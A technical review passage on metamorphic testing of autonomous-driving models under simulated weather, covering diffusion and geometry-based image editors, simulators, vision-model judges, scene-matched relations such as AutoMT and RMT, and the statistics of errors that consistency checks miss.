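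Li and colleagues checked realism by showing 34 people pairs of real and generated images. Participants could not tell which image was more realistic in 44% of cases for TACTIC and 41% for DeepRoad. They judged the real image more realistic in 94% of cases for DeepTest's filters and 86% for PreScan, a simulator. However, the survey used only 20 images per method, and participants rated whether a scene looked real, not whether the road had kept its shape.

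### Diffusion editing

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step to make a picture, guided by a description such as "a road in heavy snow". It can produce many kinds of weather without special training, but it needs some constraint to keep the scene the same. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 survey, reports that text instructions can be unreliable when precise properties of objects matter.

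One way to constrain image editing is to protect certain pixels. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three approaches on simulator images. The first edited the whole image according to an instruction. The second, inpainting, repainted everything except the road. The third followed inpainting with a pass over the whole image to blend the old and new parts, guided by the original outlines. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the approach, and inpainting did best.

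Inpainting preserves the road well partly because it copies the road pixels. But a road that still looks dry and sunlit in a snowy landscape misrepresents driving in snow. Protecting cars and pedestrians in the same way would leave the weather effects off the objects the detector has to find.

Another constraint is to preserve outlines but let colours and textures change. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this in several steps. One model captions the image. A language model then identifies which details could change without affecting the correct answer and rewrites the caption, for example from "cloudy" to "snowy". A diffusion model draws the new scene from the new caption and the original outlines.

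The team asked people to check 100 generated images based on SHIFT, a collection of simulated driving scenes. The raters judged that the tool had preserved the road in 98.9% of images and the vehicles in 100%, but the pedestrians in only 84.6%. After excluding images on which the raters disagreed, the team had only 13 images for the pedestrian figure, two of which failed. The true failure rate for pedestrians could plausibly be from about 4% to 42%.

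This uncertainty affects the main result for driving. A segmentation model's accuracy on pedestrians fell from 72% on the original images to 38% on the generated ones. If the tool had erased 15% of the pedestrians and the model had recognised the rest as well as before, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 61%, leaving most of the drop unexplained. If the tool had erased 42%, the missing pedestrians would explain nearly all of the drop.

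A second check, on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, shows why testers should measure validity among the violations. Raters accepted 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen images, but only 82.7% of those that the classifier ResNet-18 had misclassified. The lower figure is the relevant one for judging violations. Bad edits should be more common among the errors, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile. ResNet-18 misclassified 53% of the generated images, so if 17% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all the images would be invalid, not 0.3%. The team used two types of question, which may explain some of the difference.

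### Newer editors and the meaning of a violation

In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) included in each requirement the condition under which it applies. For example, if another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. They used an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, and prompted it to change one feature that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour, and leave everything else unchanged. For each feature, they made 10 edits of each of 100 images.

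Automated checks found that the required condition still held in 93.4% of the edited images on average, and in 91.3% of the driving images. The team looked at some of the worst-scoring cases, found the road and surrounding objects unchanged, and concluded that the checks underestimated how many images were valid. This is plausible because the classifiers used for the driving images were only 94.5% accurate on average, so they would reject about one image in 18 even if the editor made no mistakes. With that error rate, the checks also could not show whether the editor spoiled a few percent of the images.

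On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed an error. Lighting changes made the driving model fail 19% of tests of the rule that the car should accelerate at a green light when the lane ahead is clear, and 29% of tests of the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane. The team edited the weather only in photographs from Mars, in which a model had to find large rocks. Dust storms made it fail 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. The study therefore supports the method more than it supports any conclusion about rain or snow on roads.

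Diffusion editing can also help warn of crashes. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) used Stable Diffusion XL to edit images from Udacity's driving simulator. Their three relations required the steering to stay within a tolerance when the background changed, when snow partly covered the road, or when the lane became narrower. They then checked whether violations predicted crashes in the simulator.

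| Method | Crashes predicted | Crashes missed | False warnings | Correctly gave no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow relation | 141 | 55 | 72 | 408 |
| DeepRoad | 44 | 152 | 250 | 3,651 |

The snow relation did best of the three, predicting 72% of the crashes. Its warnings were right 66% of the time, compared with 15% for DeepRoad's, but that comparison is misleading because the team tested the snow relation on only 480 cases without a crash and DeepRoad on 3,901. The snow relation gave a false warning in 15% of its crash-free cases. At that rate, 3,901 such cases would produce about 585 false warnings, and only 19% of all its warnings would be right. It still caught far more crashes than DeepRoad, but its rate of false warnings in crash-free cases was more than twice as high.

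### Editing based on scene geometry

An editor that knows the shape of a scene can put the weather in the right places. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWeather4D*, start with an ordinary driving video and estimate the distance, surface direction, colour and roughness at each pixel. They then change the weather in three stages:

1. The first stage changes the surfaces. It piles snow on those that face upwards, adds puddles to the road and hides falling rain behind nearer objects.
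2. The second recalculates the light. Fog weakens distant objects more than near ones, and at night headlights and street lamps light up the road around them.
3. A video diffusion model adds realistic texture. It starts with the frames from the second stage and follows their outlines.

The tester can set the thickness of the fog as a number and use it with the estimated distances to work out which objects should still be visible. A relation such as "keep every object within 50 m" requires this information. The tester could also thicken the fog gradually and see when the detector first loses each car. Liu and colleagues suggest using such sequences for testing but leave this to future work.

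The evaluation of AutoWeather4D used 120 videos from Waymo's public dataset, each converted to rain, snow, fog and night. To check that vehicles had stayed in place, it compared an existing detector's boxes on the edited frames with boxes based on lidar labels. The average intersection over union was 0.915, against 0.913 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a large video model that doesn't use AutoWeather4D's step-by-step physics. That difference is negligible, but 12 human raters saw a clearer one, preferring AutoWeather4D 83% of the time.

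The box measure is also a flawed check on test images, because a low score may mean either that the editor distorted a car or that fog made an intact car harder to detect. This ambiguity matters less when comparing editors in the same weather, but a tester who discarded every low-scoring video would also discard some of the failures that the test is meant to find.

Estimating distances also leaves some risk of accidental changes. If the estimate puts a pedestrian at the distance of the wall behind, the fog will hide the person too soon. The diffusion model in the last stage can also alter details. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to add heavy fog while preserving distant background objects.

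### Simulators

A simulator generates the whole scene, so nothing about it has to be estimated. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) used the AirSim simulator to create MDS-A, a collection of drone images of a simulated city. One set of examples shows the view from exactly the same camera position in clear air, dust, fog, rain, snow and falling maple leaves. These images have no position error to correct, whereas even the most carefully recorded real pairs can be several centimetres apart.

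The collection is not made up of such pairs. The drone took the training and test images from random positions, looking straight down. The clear training set contains 13,320 labelled objects and the foggy one 11,099, each in 1,000 images, so the two sets differ in content as well as weather. A tester who wanted pairs would have to run the simulator again and save every view in each condition. For driving, the camera would also have to be at road level, because a view from above does not show how fog hides distant traffic.

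A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can label the images automatically, and the tester can measure accuracy directly. Simulated pairs, like ACDC's labelled pairs, are still useful for finding out how reliable a consistency check is.

The results are less certain to apply to real streets. Simulated images can now look convincing to people. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people gave simulated road images an average naturalness score of 3.89, against 3.98 for real ones. Vision-language models also scored the two almost equally. But an image that looks natural to people may still affect a perception model differently from a photograph.

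*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares the internal activity that generated and real images cause in the model under test. On a measure based on appearance and output, 50% of the generated images counted as good, compared with 35% to 41% on the measure of internal activity, depending on the task. According to the paper, this gap comes partly from how it defines the two scores, and the experiment used only 96 source images. The comparison therefore does not show how often a realistic image misleads a test.

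### Checking the edited images

Since people cannot inspect every image, many teams use other vision models as judges. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used two overlay libraries and four generative editors to add fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear images from ACDC. Three vision-language models then compared each edited image with its source. A model accepted an edited image only if it judged the weather convincing and the scene unchanged, apart from objects that the weather would hide.

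The best generative editor had about 3.6 times the acceptance rate of the better overlay library. Fog was the easiest condition to produce, and night remained difficult. The judges also rejected some genuine bad-weather photographs, and for most conditions they accepted the leading editors' images at least as often as the real ones. The edited images were not necessarily more faithful, since an editor told to add heavy rain may produce an obvious downpour, while a real photograph may show only a damp road. The judges also saw the real images without a source image for comparison, so the acceptance rates for real and edited images measure slightly different things.

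As a second check, Ruck and colleagues measured how close the edited images were to real bad-weather images, using features from two other networks. This is useful evidence about the overall look of the weather, but it is not designed to detect a missing pedestrian. The team has not yet validated the method against human judgements. Two of the three judges also came from OpenAI and Google, which made two of the editors, and related models may find the same kinds of image convincing.

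Like a condition detector, a filter can share blind spots with the perception model under test. Suppose a tester edits 1,000 sunny images, each with one pedestrian, and the editor erases the pedestrian in 50 of them. In the other 950, the detector misses 30 pedestrians who are still plainly visible. The test reports 80 violations, of which 30 are real errors. (All the numbers are invented.)

The tester then adds a filter that discards an edited image if a second detector finds no pedestrian in it. The filter removes all 50 bad edits. But if the second detector has similar weaknesses and misses 20 of the 30 visible pedestrians that the first detector missed, the filter removes those images too. The 10 remaining violations are all real errors, so the filter seems to have worked perfectly, but it has hidden two thirds of the first detector's errors.

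Having people inspect the violations would be safer. The tester knows where the pedestrian stood in the source image, so a person has to look at only 80 small areas and decide whether someone is still visible there. This keeps all 30 real errors and removes the 50 false alarms. Inspecting the violations would not reveal an editor that makes the task too easy, for example by redrawing a half-hidden cyclist as a complete one. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that most large diffusion models learn to produce standard, normally shaped images, so this is a realistic concern. The tester should therefore also inspect a random sample of the pairs that passed.

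### Choosing between recorded and generated pairs

Recorded pairs are better evidence of what real weather does to an image, but generated pairs are better for testing whether a system detects moving objects. The two kinds also produce false alarms for different reasons, so each can help check the other.

For example, a tester could take the clear images from ACDC, generate a night version of each, and run a segmentation model on both the generated and the real night images. The comparison would cover only buildings, road and other fixed parts of the scene. The generated pairs should have fewer violations because, unlike the recorded pairs, their views line up exactly. If they have more, the editor is either distorting the scene or making the night darker than the real one. The tester should find out which before using the same editor to test pedestrians, for whom there are no recorded pairs.

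## What have tests found when the relation is chosen to fit the scene?

Most of the weather tests described so far apply one relation to every image. A test can instead match the relation to the scene in each image. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete system of this kind. The system uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations, and a vision-language model to describe the scene so that it can pick a matching relation. Because it tests end-to-end driving models, it compares speed and steering rather than detected objects.

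### From a traffic rule to a verdict

One of the traffic rules tells drivers to stop at a steady red light before entering a crosswalk or intersection. AutoMT turns it into a test in five steps:

1. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each rewrite the rule as a relation. One version is: given that the car approaches an intersection, when AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. GPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the rule supports it, and AutoMT stores the version with the best score.
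2. GPT-4o looks at a recorded scene and reports the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects. AutoMT adds the car's recorded speed and steering angle.
3. GPT-4o searches the stored relations for one that fits this description. If several fit, it should prefer the one that AutoMT has used least. The red-light relation would suit a moving car near an intersection.
4. An image editor adds the red light. (For a change to the whole scene, such as rain, AutoMT uses a different editor.) A video model then turns the edited image into a short sequence of frames.
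5. The driving model predicts a speed for each frame, and AutoMT takes the median. This must fall below a lower bound, which AutoMT calculates from the variation in the predictions of all the models it is testing.

The "given" part of the relation is the condition under which it applies, and the "then" part is the requirement on the outputs. The bound in the last step makes a model's verdict depend partly on the other models in the experiment, so adding an erratic model would change the tolerance for all of them.

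In one red-light test, the driving model passed because it slowed down, and the relation requires only a lower speed. The traffic rule requires a stop, and drivers who watched the video thought the model should have stopped completely. Liang and colleagues note that end-to-end models rarely predict a speed of zero because of biases in their training data.

Three experts in metamorphic testing compared the relations with the original rules, 38 from Germany and 72 from California. About 93% of their ratings for Germany and 94% for California were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two of the relations they criticised are right only in some scenes. One requires the car to slow down when AutoMT adds a 50 km/h speed limit sign, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. The other requires the car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if the car is waiting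 at the intersection. Liang and colleagues say the matching step excludes such cases because it takes the car's speed into account, but they don't report how often it does so correctly.

### Valid tests and violations

Liang and colleagues compared AutoMT with three other ways of choosing a relation, testing six driving models on 217 recorded cases from Germany and 167 from California. In the first, GPT-4o wrote a relation directly from the scene. In the second, GPT-4o also received the traffic rules. The third was a random choice from nine relations that people had written for earlier studies.

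A follow-up counted as valid if it passed three automated checks: the road type had stayed the same, the parts of the relation were consistent with each other, and the intended edit was visible.

| Method | Valid, Germany | Valid, California | Same road type, Germany | Same road type, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.74% | 47.90% | 98.90% | 97.72% |
| GPT-4o, scene only | 36.13% | 32.10% | 82.58% | 78.44% |
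| GPT-4o, scene and rules | 31.52% | 19.64% | 80.37% | 60.48% |
| Hand-written relations | 50.41% | 38.80% | 99.17% | 99.76% |

Hand-written relations scored even higher than AutoMT on road type without any scene matching, so AutoMT's high score is weak evidence of good scene detection. The hand-written relations apply to any road, so the road type hardly matters. Several of AutoMT's published examples also begin with "any roads", whereas one GPT-4o baseline specified "a narrow urban street with parked cars on both sides". An edited image is much more likely to keep matching "any roads" than the narrow street. GPT-4o also both described the scenes and checked the road type, so a case would pass if it misidentified the road the same way both times.

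Most invalid cases failed because the edit was not visible. AutoMT's edits passed the visibility check in only 46% of German and 50% of Californian cases. This left about 88 valid follow-ups from Germany and 80 from California in an average run.

AutoMT reported more violations than the other methods for all six models in both regions. Its average violation rate across the models was 19.4% in Germany and 15.3% in California, compared with 12.4% and 12.0% for the hand-written relations. However, AutoMT's valid follow-ups contained 46 kinds of edit, including road collisions and dust storms, while the hand-written relations allowed only nine. The extra violations may come from this variety rather than from a better match between relation and scene.

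The two GPT-4o baselines don't isolate the effect of scene detection either, because they also used the scene but lacked AutoMT's fixed vocabulary and its store of checked relations. A fairer comparison would keep AutoMT's relations and editors but choose the relation at random. If human-confirmed violations then became rarer, the difference would be due to the matching step.

### Do drivers agree with the verdicts?

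Liang and colleagues showed 118 valid pairs of videos to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the model's predicted speed or steering was reasonable after the change. The results, as shares of all cases, were:

| AutoMT's verdict | Drivers found the behaviour unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 29.3% | 14.8% (false positives) |
| No violation | 19.0% (false negatives) | 36.9% |

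Drivers and AutoMT agreed in 66.2% of cases. AutoMT reported a violation in 44.1% of cases. The drivers confirmed about two thirds of those violations (29.3% of all cases) and disagreed with the rest (14.8%). That is better than chance, but not by a wide margin, because the drivers found the behaviour unreasonable in 48.3% of all cases, so a test that reported violations at random would have been right about that often.

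AutoMT also missed problems, passing about 39% (19.0/48.3) of the cases that the drivers found unreasonable. All 118 pairs had passed the validity checks, so edits that failed those checks cannot explain these disagreements.

The drivers are an imperfect standard because they sometimes disagreed with each other, so no test could match all of them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.25, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

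In one of the false positives, AutoMT changed the weather to snow and the driving model kept its speed. The relation required the car to slow down, so AutoMT reported a violation, but drivers judged the conditions safe enough for a steady speed. Liang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different driving habits and maintain that, in principle, a car should slow down in snow. The need to slow down depends on how much snow is on the road and on the car's initial speed, and a scene label of just "snow" includes neither.

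### Same steering or lower speed?

In earlier work, *DeepTest* (2017) and *DeepRoad* require nearly the same steering angle in rain as in sunshine, and the snow relation of Zhang and colleagues keeps the direction and angle of the lane unchanged. These requirements are compatible with requiring a lower speed, because a car in the rain should follow the same lane more slowly. But a model can do well on these requirements and badly on speed, or the reverse.

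Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested both kinds of relation on three network designs. Their tool, RMT, lets the tester write a rule in ordinary English, such as "If the driving time changes into night, then the ego-vehicle should slow down" (the ego-vehicle is the car under test). It then edits the images and checks the outputs. These are the violation rates on 942 road images:

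| Network | Rain: steering should stay the same | Night: speed should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 2.1% | 93.1% |
| VGG16 | 58.0% | 29.0% |
| ResNet101 | 0.2% | 24.0% |

Epoch looks excellent in the steering test and very poor in the speed test, probably in part because its predictions respond too little to changes in the image, which helps only when the output should stay the same. Epoch also failed to slow down in 55% of cases when RMT added a pedestrian at the roadside, compared with 9% for VGG16 and 13% for ResNet101. The comparison between rain and night is not controlled, because the conditions differ and the team trained the networks separately for speed and steering, but it still shows that a low violation rate means little unless the tester knows which output should have changed.

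The night rule comes from a German driving handbook, which tells people to drive more slowly because they cannot see as far, but does not say by how much. When Deng and colleagues required a reduction of at least 10%, VGG16's violation rate rose from 29% to 69%, while ResNet101's rose only from 24% to 27%. With a required reduction of 50%, the rates were 96% and 79%. The tester therefore has to choose the required reduction, and that choice can affect the violation rate more than the choice of network does.

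Deng and colleagues also asked people with driving experience to rate VGG16's predictions from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Predictions that broke the night rule averaged about 5, so the drivers mostly found them acceptable. For violations of the rules about pedestrians, speed limit signs and lane lines, the median was 6. Deng and colleagues conclude that the violations are likely to be real errors, but the ratings don't support that conclusion. These ratings and AutoMT's snow case suggest that many drivers don't consider a lower speed necessary whenever conditions get worse.

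RMT includes a simple check on the scene condition. It discards a pair if the generated night image is almost identical to the original, because the original was probably taken at night already. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps, because the night test used all 942 images and the check apparently removed none of them.

### Preconditions in a simulator

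In a simulator, the tester decides what each scene contains and doesn't need to detect it. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this using the CARLA simulator. They compared the published version of InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, with one they had retrained on additional data.

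The team used 11 relations. Five require the car to slow down, for example when day turns to night, when sunshine turns to rain or when a pedestrian appears ahead. The other six require the steering to stay the same while the car avoids an obstacle, for example when the obstacle moves at a different speed. Before applying a relation, the team made sure the source scene met the relation's preconditions. A relation about avoiding an obstacle needs a scene with an obstacle that the car can detect and tries to avoid, because unchanged steering on an empty road would not show that the car can avoid anything.

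A search program then varied both the starting scene and the change to it, looking for cases in which one version broke a relation much more severely than the other. The score for each case was

|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

where E measures how far a version departs from the required behaviour. A value of zero or less means that it did not break the relation. CARLA can produce slightly different results each time it runs a scene, so the team repeated any test with a violation above 0.2 twice more and used the median. This should remove some false alarms caused by the simulator.

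In one case, the car crossed an intersection in clear weather. The search added a pedestrian to the crosswalk and changed the weather to rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. This is a serious failure, but it does not show that the rain contributed, because the search added the pedestrian and the rain together.

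For the five slow-down relations, the search found cases with an average score of 1.55, compared with 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random search. These scores measure differences between two versions, so they are weak evidence of how often either one fails in rain. If both versions failed equally to respond to the rain, the score would be zero.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues didn't run the tests without the preconditions, so the study cannot show how many false alarms the preconditions prevented. They measured the effect of a separate restriction, which favours test scenes similar to about 800 scenes from ordinary simulated drives. When the search started from those scenes and had to stay close to them, the average distance to the nearest one fell by 47%. But the search found 34% fewer distinct cases, and their average score fell by 35%.

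The more ordinary scenes exposed fewer and milder differences. This trade-off involves a scene's realism, which is separate from whether a relation applies to it. For example, a street with an unlikely arrangement of parked lorries could be suitable for testing obstacle avoidance, but an empty road is unsuitable even though it is realistic.

### Comparing light rain with heavy rain

A tester can also compare different strengths of the same condition. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses 75 relations, which cover these comparisons and changes to other objects on the road. Some relations compare light rain with medium or heavy rain. Others start from a slightly darkened image and make it darker in four steps. Unlike a single comparison between sun and rain, this can show at what point a model's behaviour starts to change.

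The team altered 5,615 road images and tested three models from a Udacity competition: Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo. They measured the steering angle, although the paper describes this as a test of perception systems. Rambo violated the relation in 35.3% of cases when light rain became medium rain and in 51.5% when it became heavy rain. Autumn's rates were 10.3% and 15.1%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the steering should change under the weather relations. Its table gives these relations a formula meant for cases where it should, but its discussion treats high violation rates as a lack of robustness. The results fit the discussion better, since violations generally became more common as the two images grew less alike.

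Violation rates depend heavily on the tolerance. Averaged over all the relations, Chauffeur's violation rate was 37.8% at a tolerance of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 for their main results.

The darkness results show how much an applicability condition could matter. The last column leaves out the darkest step, which the paper calls "completely dark":

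| Model | Three milder steps | Completely dark | Average of all four | Average without the darkest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 2.3%, 3.1%, 4.2% | 45.2% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| Autumn | 5.9%, 9.2%, 19.3% | 45.1% | 19.9% | 11.5% |
| Rambo | 1.1%, 8.9%, 29.6% | 58.7% | 24.6% | 13.2% |

If the image is completely dark, it shows no road to follow, so a different steering angle is not evidence of a fault. A test that chose its relations by scene would skip this step. Chauffeur's average would then fall by more than three quarters, making it look much more robust than Rambo rather than moderately more robust. Skipping the step requires no condition detector here because the tester set the darkness, but it would require one for recorded images.

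### The missing comparison for perception

All these experiments measured how a model would drive. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested perception outputs instead, using four object detectors and simulated fog, rain, snow and four kinds of difficult light. It measured the lowest intensity at which a detector fails on each image, and found Faster R-CNN the most robust overall. That threshold is a useful measure of how much bad weather a detector can tolerate, but it does not show whether choosing relations by scene makes a consistency check more reliable.

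No published study appears to have run the same perception test with and without condition detection. In the closest comparison, Duque-Torres and colleagues restricted relations to suitable inputs, but they worked with short Python functions. The evidence that condition detection helps perception testing is therefore limited to reasoning and calculations with assumed error rates.

The experiment would not be difficult to set up. A tester could take one object detector and one collection of image pairs and run the check three times:

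- The first run would require the same objects in every pair.
- In the second, a condition detector would choose the relation or skip the pair.
- The third would use the first run's relation but skip as many pairs as the second, chosen at random.

People would then inspect the violations without knowing which run had produced them. If condition detection works, a larger share of the violations in the second run should be real errors. The random run is necessary because skipping pairs reduces the number of false alarms even when the pairs are chosen at random. The tester should also count the real errors that the first run found and the second missed, since a condition detector may skip images on which the model fails.

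## Which perception errors do consistency checks catch, and which do they miss?

A consistency check can find an error only if the model's two outputs differ. If a detector misses a cyclist in both sunshine and fog, the outputs match and the test passes. Better alignment or a better condition detector cannot make the check catch such errors, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other.

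### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a tester has a daytime and a night-time image of each of 1,000 objects, and people can see every object in both. The detector misses 50 objects by day (5%) and 150 at night (15%). These include 40 (4%) that it misses both times. (The numbers are invented.)

| Outcome | Objects | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Found in both images | 840 | Pass |
| Missed only by day | 10 | Violation |
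| Missed only at night | 110 | Violation |
| Missed in both images | 40 | Pass |

The check reports 120 violations. The detector missed 160 objects at least once, so the check finds 75% of them and never reports the other 40. In general,

violation rate = misses by day + misses at night − 2 × misses in both

which here gives 5% + 15% − 8% = 12%. Very different detectors can have the same violation rate. A detector that misses 6% of objects by day and a different 6% at night also scores 12%. So does one that misses half of all objects by day, and the same half plus another 12% at night.

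The direction of the violations is more informative. The detector lost 110 objects at night and gained 10, and this net loss of 100 equals the increase in misses from 50 to 150. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give the same identity for image classifiers, where the drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that become wrong minus the share that become right. A tester can therefore measure how much worse a detector gets at night without knowing how good it was by day.

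This works only if every detection is a real object, because a violation does not show which output is wrong. If the detector also mistook 20 shadows for pedestrians by day but not at night, the net loss would appear to be 120 instead of 100. Both outputs can also be wrong. If the detector labels a lorry as a bus by day and as a car at night, the check reports a violation, but if it labels the lorry as a bus both times, the pair passes. Wei and colleagues call the first case a changed error and the second a persistent error. Only changed errors add to the rate at which labels change.

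### How common are shared errors?

If misses by day and at night were independent, the detector in the example would miss 5% × 15% = 0.75% of the objects both times, or about 8 instead of 40. They are probably not independent, because some objects, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van, are hard to detect at any hour. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) presents evidence that even different networks tend to make correlated errors when they process data from the same sensor. A consistency check runs the same network twice, so the errors in the two runs are probably correlated too.

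Assuming that a detector's day and night misses are independent can lead to a badly wrong estimate of how many objects it misses both times. Researchers who count a hidden population often take two samples and use the overlap to estimate how many people both missed. The standard formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, assumes the samples are independent and estimates the total by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap. The detector found 950 objects by day, 850 at night and 840 both times, so the formula gives a total of 950 × 850 / 840, or about 961. The detector found 960 objects at least once, so the formula implies about one shared miss, when there were actually 40. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017) point out in *On the estimation of population size* that the two samples are often dependent in practice.

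*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) replaces the assumption of independence with a limit on how strong the dependence can be. One measure of dependence is the odds ratio, which is 1 when the misses are independent. If the tester in the example allowed for an odds ratio of up to 10, the estimate would rise to at most 13 shared misses. The true ratio is about 30, but the tester could not learn this from the detector's outputs alone.

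Adding lidar and radar detections to the two camera outputs could help, since a pedestrian in dark clothes may be hard to see in both images but still reflect lidar's laser pulses. A tester could combine these signals using latent-class models, which estimate the accuracy of several imperfect signals from how often they agree. Some versions allow for dependent errors. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane-keeping systems, describes latent-class models.

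None of the driving studies described here counts all four outcomes, but a large study of language models comes close. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using questions with known answers:

| | Source output correct | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
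| Violation | 11% | 10% |

When the source output was wrong, the relation still held about 73% of the time (27 of 37). Some of those outputs may have been acceptable answers that the labels omitted, but the share was 79% in a task with only three possible answers, where such omissions are less of a problem. Newer models make shared errors too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were each consistent but wrong in about 5% of cases. These rates don't apply to object detection, but they show that shared errors can outnumber those a consistency check finds.

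A different relation can expose some of the errors that a consistency check misses. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) works out which edits to a chart can reveal which errors in models that read values from charts. For example, if a model multiplies every value by the same wrong factor, redrawing the chart in another style does not reveal the error, because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

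The same reasoning applies to distance estimates. Suppose a model places every car 10% too close, in any weather. A test that compares its estimates in sun and fog will pass. If the test car moves 10 m towards a parked car that is 40 m away, the model's estimate falls from 36 m to 27 m, a change of 9 m instead of 10 m, which exposes the error. But if the model places every car 2 m too close, its estimate falls from 38 m to 28 m and the test passes. The tester therefore needs to combine several kinds of relation, and even then may miss some errors.

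### When a more consistent model is worse

A developer might compare an updated detector with the original by counting violations. Two invented updates show how this can go wrong:

| Detector | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed in both | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 150 | 40 | 120 |
| Update A | 20 | 150 | 10 | 150 |
| Update B | 150 | 150 | 145 | 10 |

Update A finds 30 more objects by day than the original and loses none at night, yet it has more violations, because the original missed those 30 objects both by day and at night, while Update A misses them only at night. Update B misses three times as many objects by day as the original but has almost no violations.

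Training a model to be consistent makes consistent errors more likely, so Larsson and colleagues added a few labelled images to their training data. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a study of agreement across redrawn charts, reports that accuracy on chart types kept out of training fell by 8.4 to 18.8 percentage points in all five fine-tuning runs. The training charts included scatter plots, for which the model's majority answer was often wrong before fine-tuning. Accuracy on scatter plots fell to between 0 and 6% on two of the three versions of the dataset.

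High agreement can even be a warning sign. An object detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and keeps the one with the highest confidence. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy tended to be lower when a low-confidence box closely matched the discarded boxes around it. They explain that the detector keeps proposing boxes where there is no object. Accuracy tended to be higher when many of the overlapping boxes had high confidence. A tester should therefore record confidence as well as agreement.

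### Comparisons with labelled tests

*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* compares its metamorphic testing tool, MET-POSE, with a conventional test on the same images. Both tested Google's MediaPipe Holistic, which locates points such as shoulders and elbows on a human body. The conventional test measured how far the system's points were from hand-labelled points on 835 film stills. MET-POSE altered each still, for example by brightening, darkening, blurring or rotating it, and measured how far the system's points were from where they should have been.

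With a very strict error threshold, MET-POSE and the labelled test both failed nearly every image. With looser thresholds and a broad set of relations, MET-POSE failed many more images than the labelled test did. The two sets of failing images only partly overlapped, so each method found problems the other missed. The study also concludes that MET-POSE found larger errors overall, because it reported more failures at high thresholds.

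The comparison gives MET-POSE an advantage, however, because the labelled test checked one output per image, while the full metamorphic test used 122 settings and failed an image if any of them caused a violation. If each setting had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 92% of images would fail even if the system made no errors. The full set also included alterations that the researchers considered unsuitable for this system, but MET-POSE still found more failures than the labelled test when it used a smaller set chosen to avoid them.

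The error sizes are not quite comparable either. The labelled test measures the distance between an output and the true position, whereas MET-POSE measures the distance between two outputs, which may be wrong in opposite directions. If the system detected a person in only one of the two images, MET-POSE recorded an infinite error. If it detected nobody in either, MET-POSE recorded a pass, although every still image contained at least one person.

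Cho and colleagues found the reverse. Labels exposed a wrong source output in about 37% of their tests, while relations were violated in about 21%. They counted each relation separately, so violating one of many relations did not make the source input count as a failure. Which method finds more faults seems to depend largely on how many attempts each gets.

The robot study *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* shows the effect of the threshold. It ran 9,320 pairs of simulated tasks, such as picking up an apple. One check looked at whether the robot completed the task in the follow-up run, and the other at whether its path changed as expected. The robot failed 4,295 follow-up tasks:

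| Allowed difference between paths | Task failures that also broke a relation | Violations without a task failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,655 (85%) | 3,527 |
| 0.2 m | 2,519 (59%) | 1,991 |
| 0.3 m | 1,418 (33%) | 882 |

Some violations without a task failure were real problems, such as collisions or unstable grips, and others may have been harmless detours. The study used only source runs in which the robot succeeded, so it excluded cases where the robot would have failed both times. Including those cases would probably have lowered the share of failures that the relations caught.

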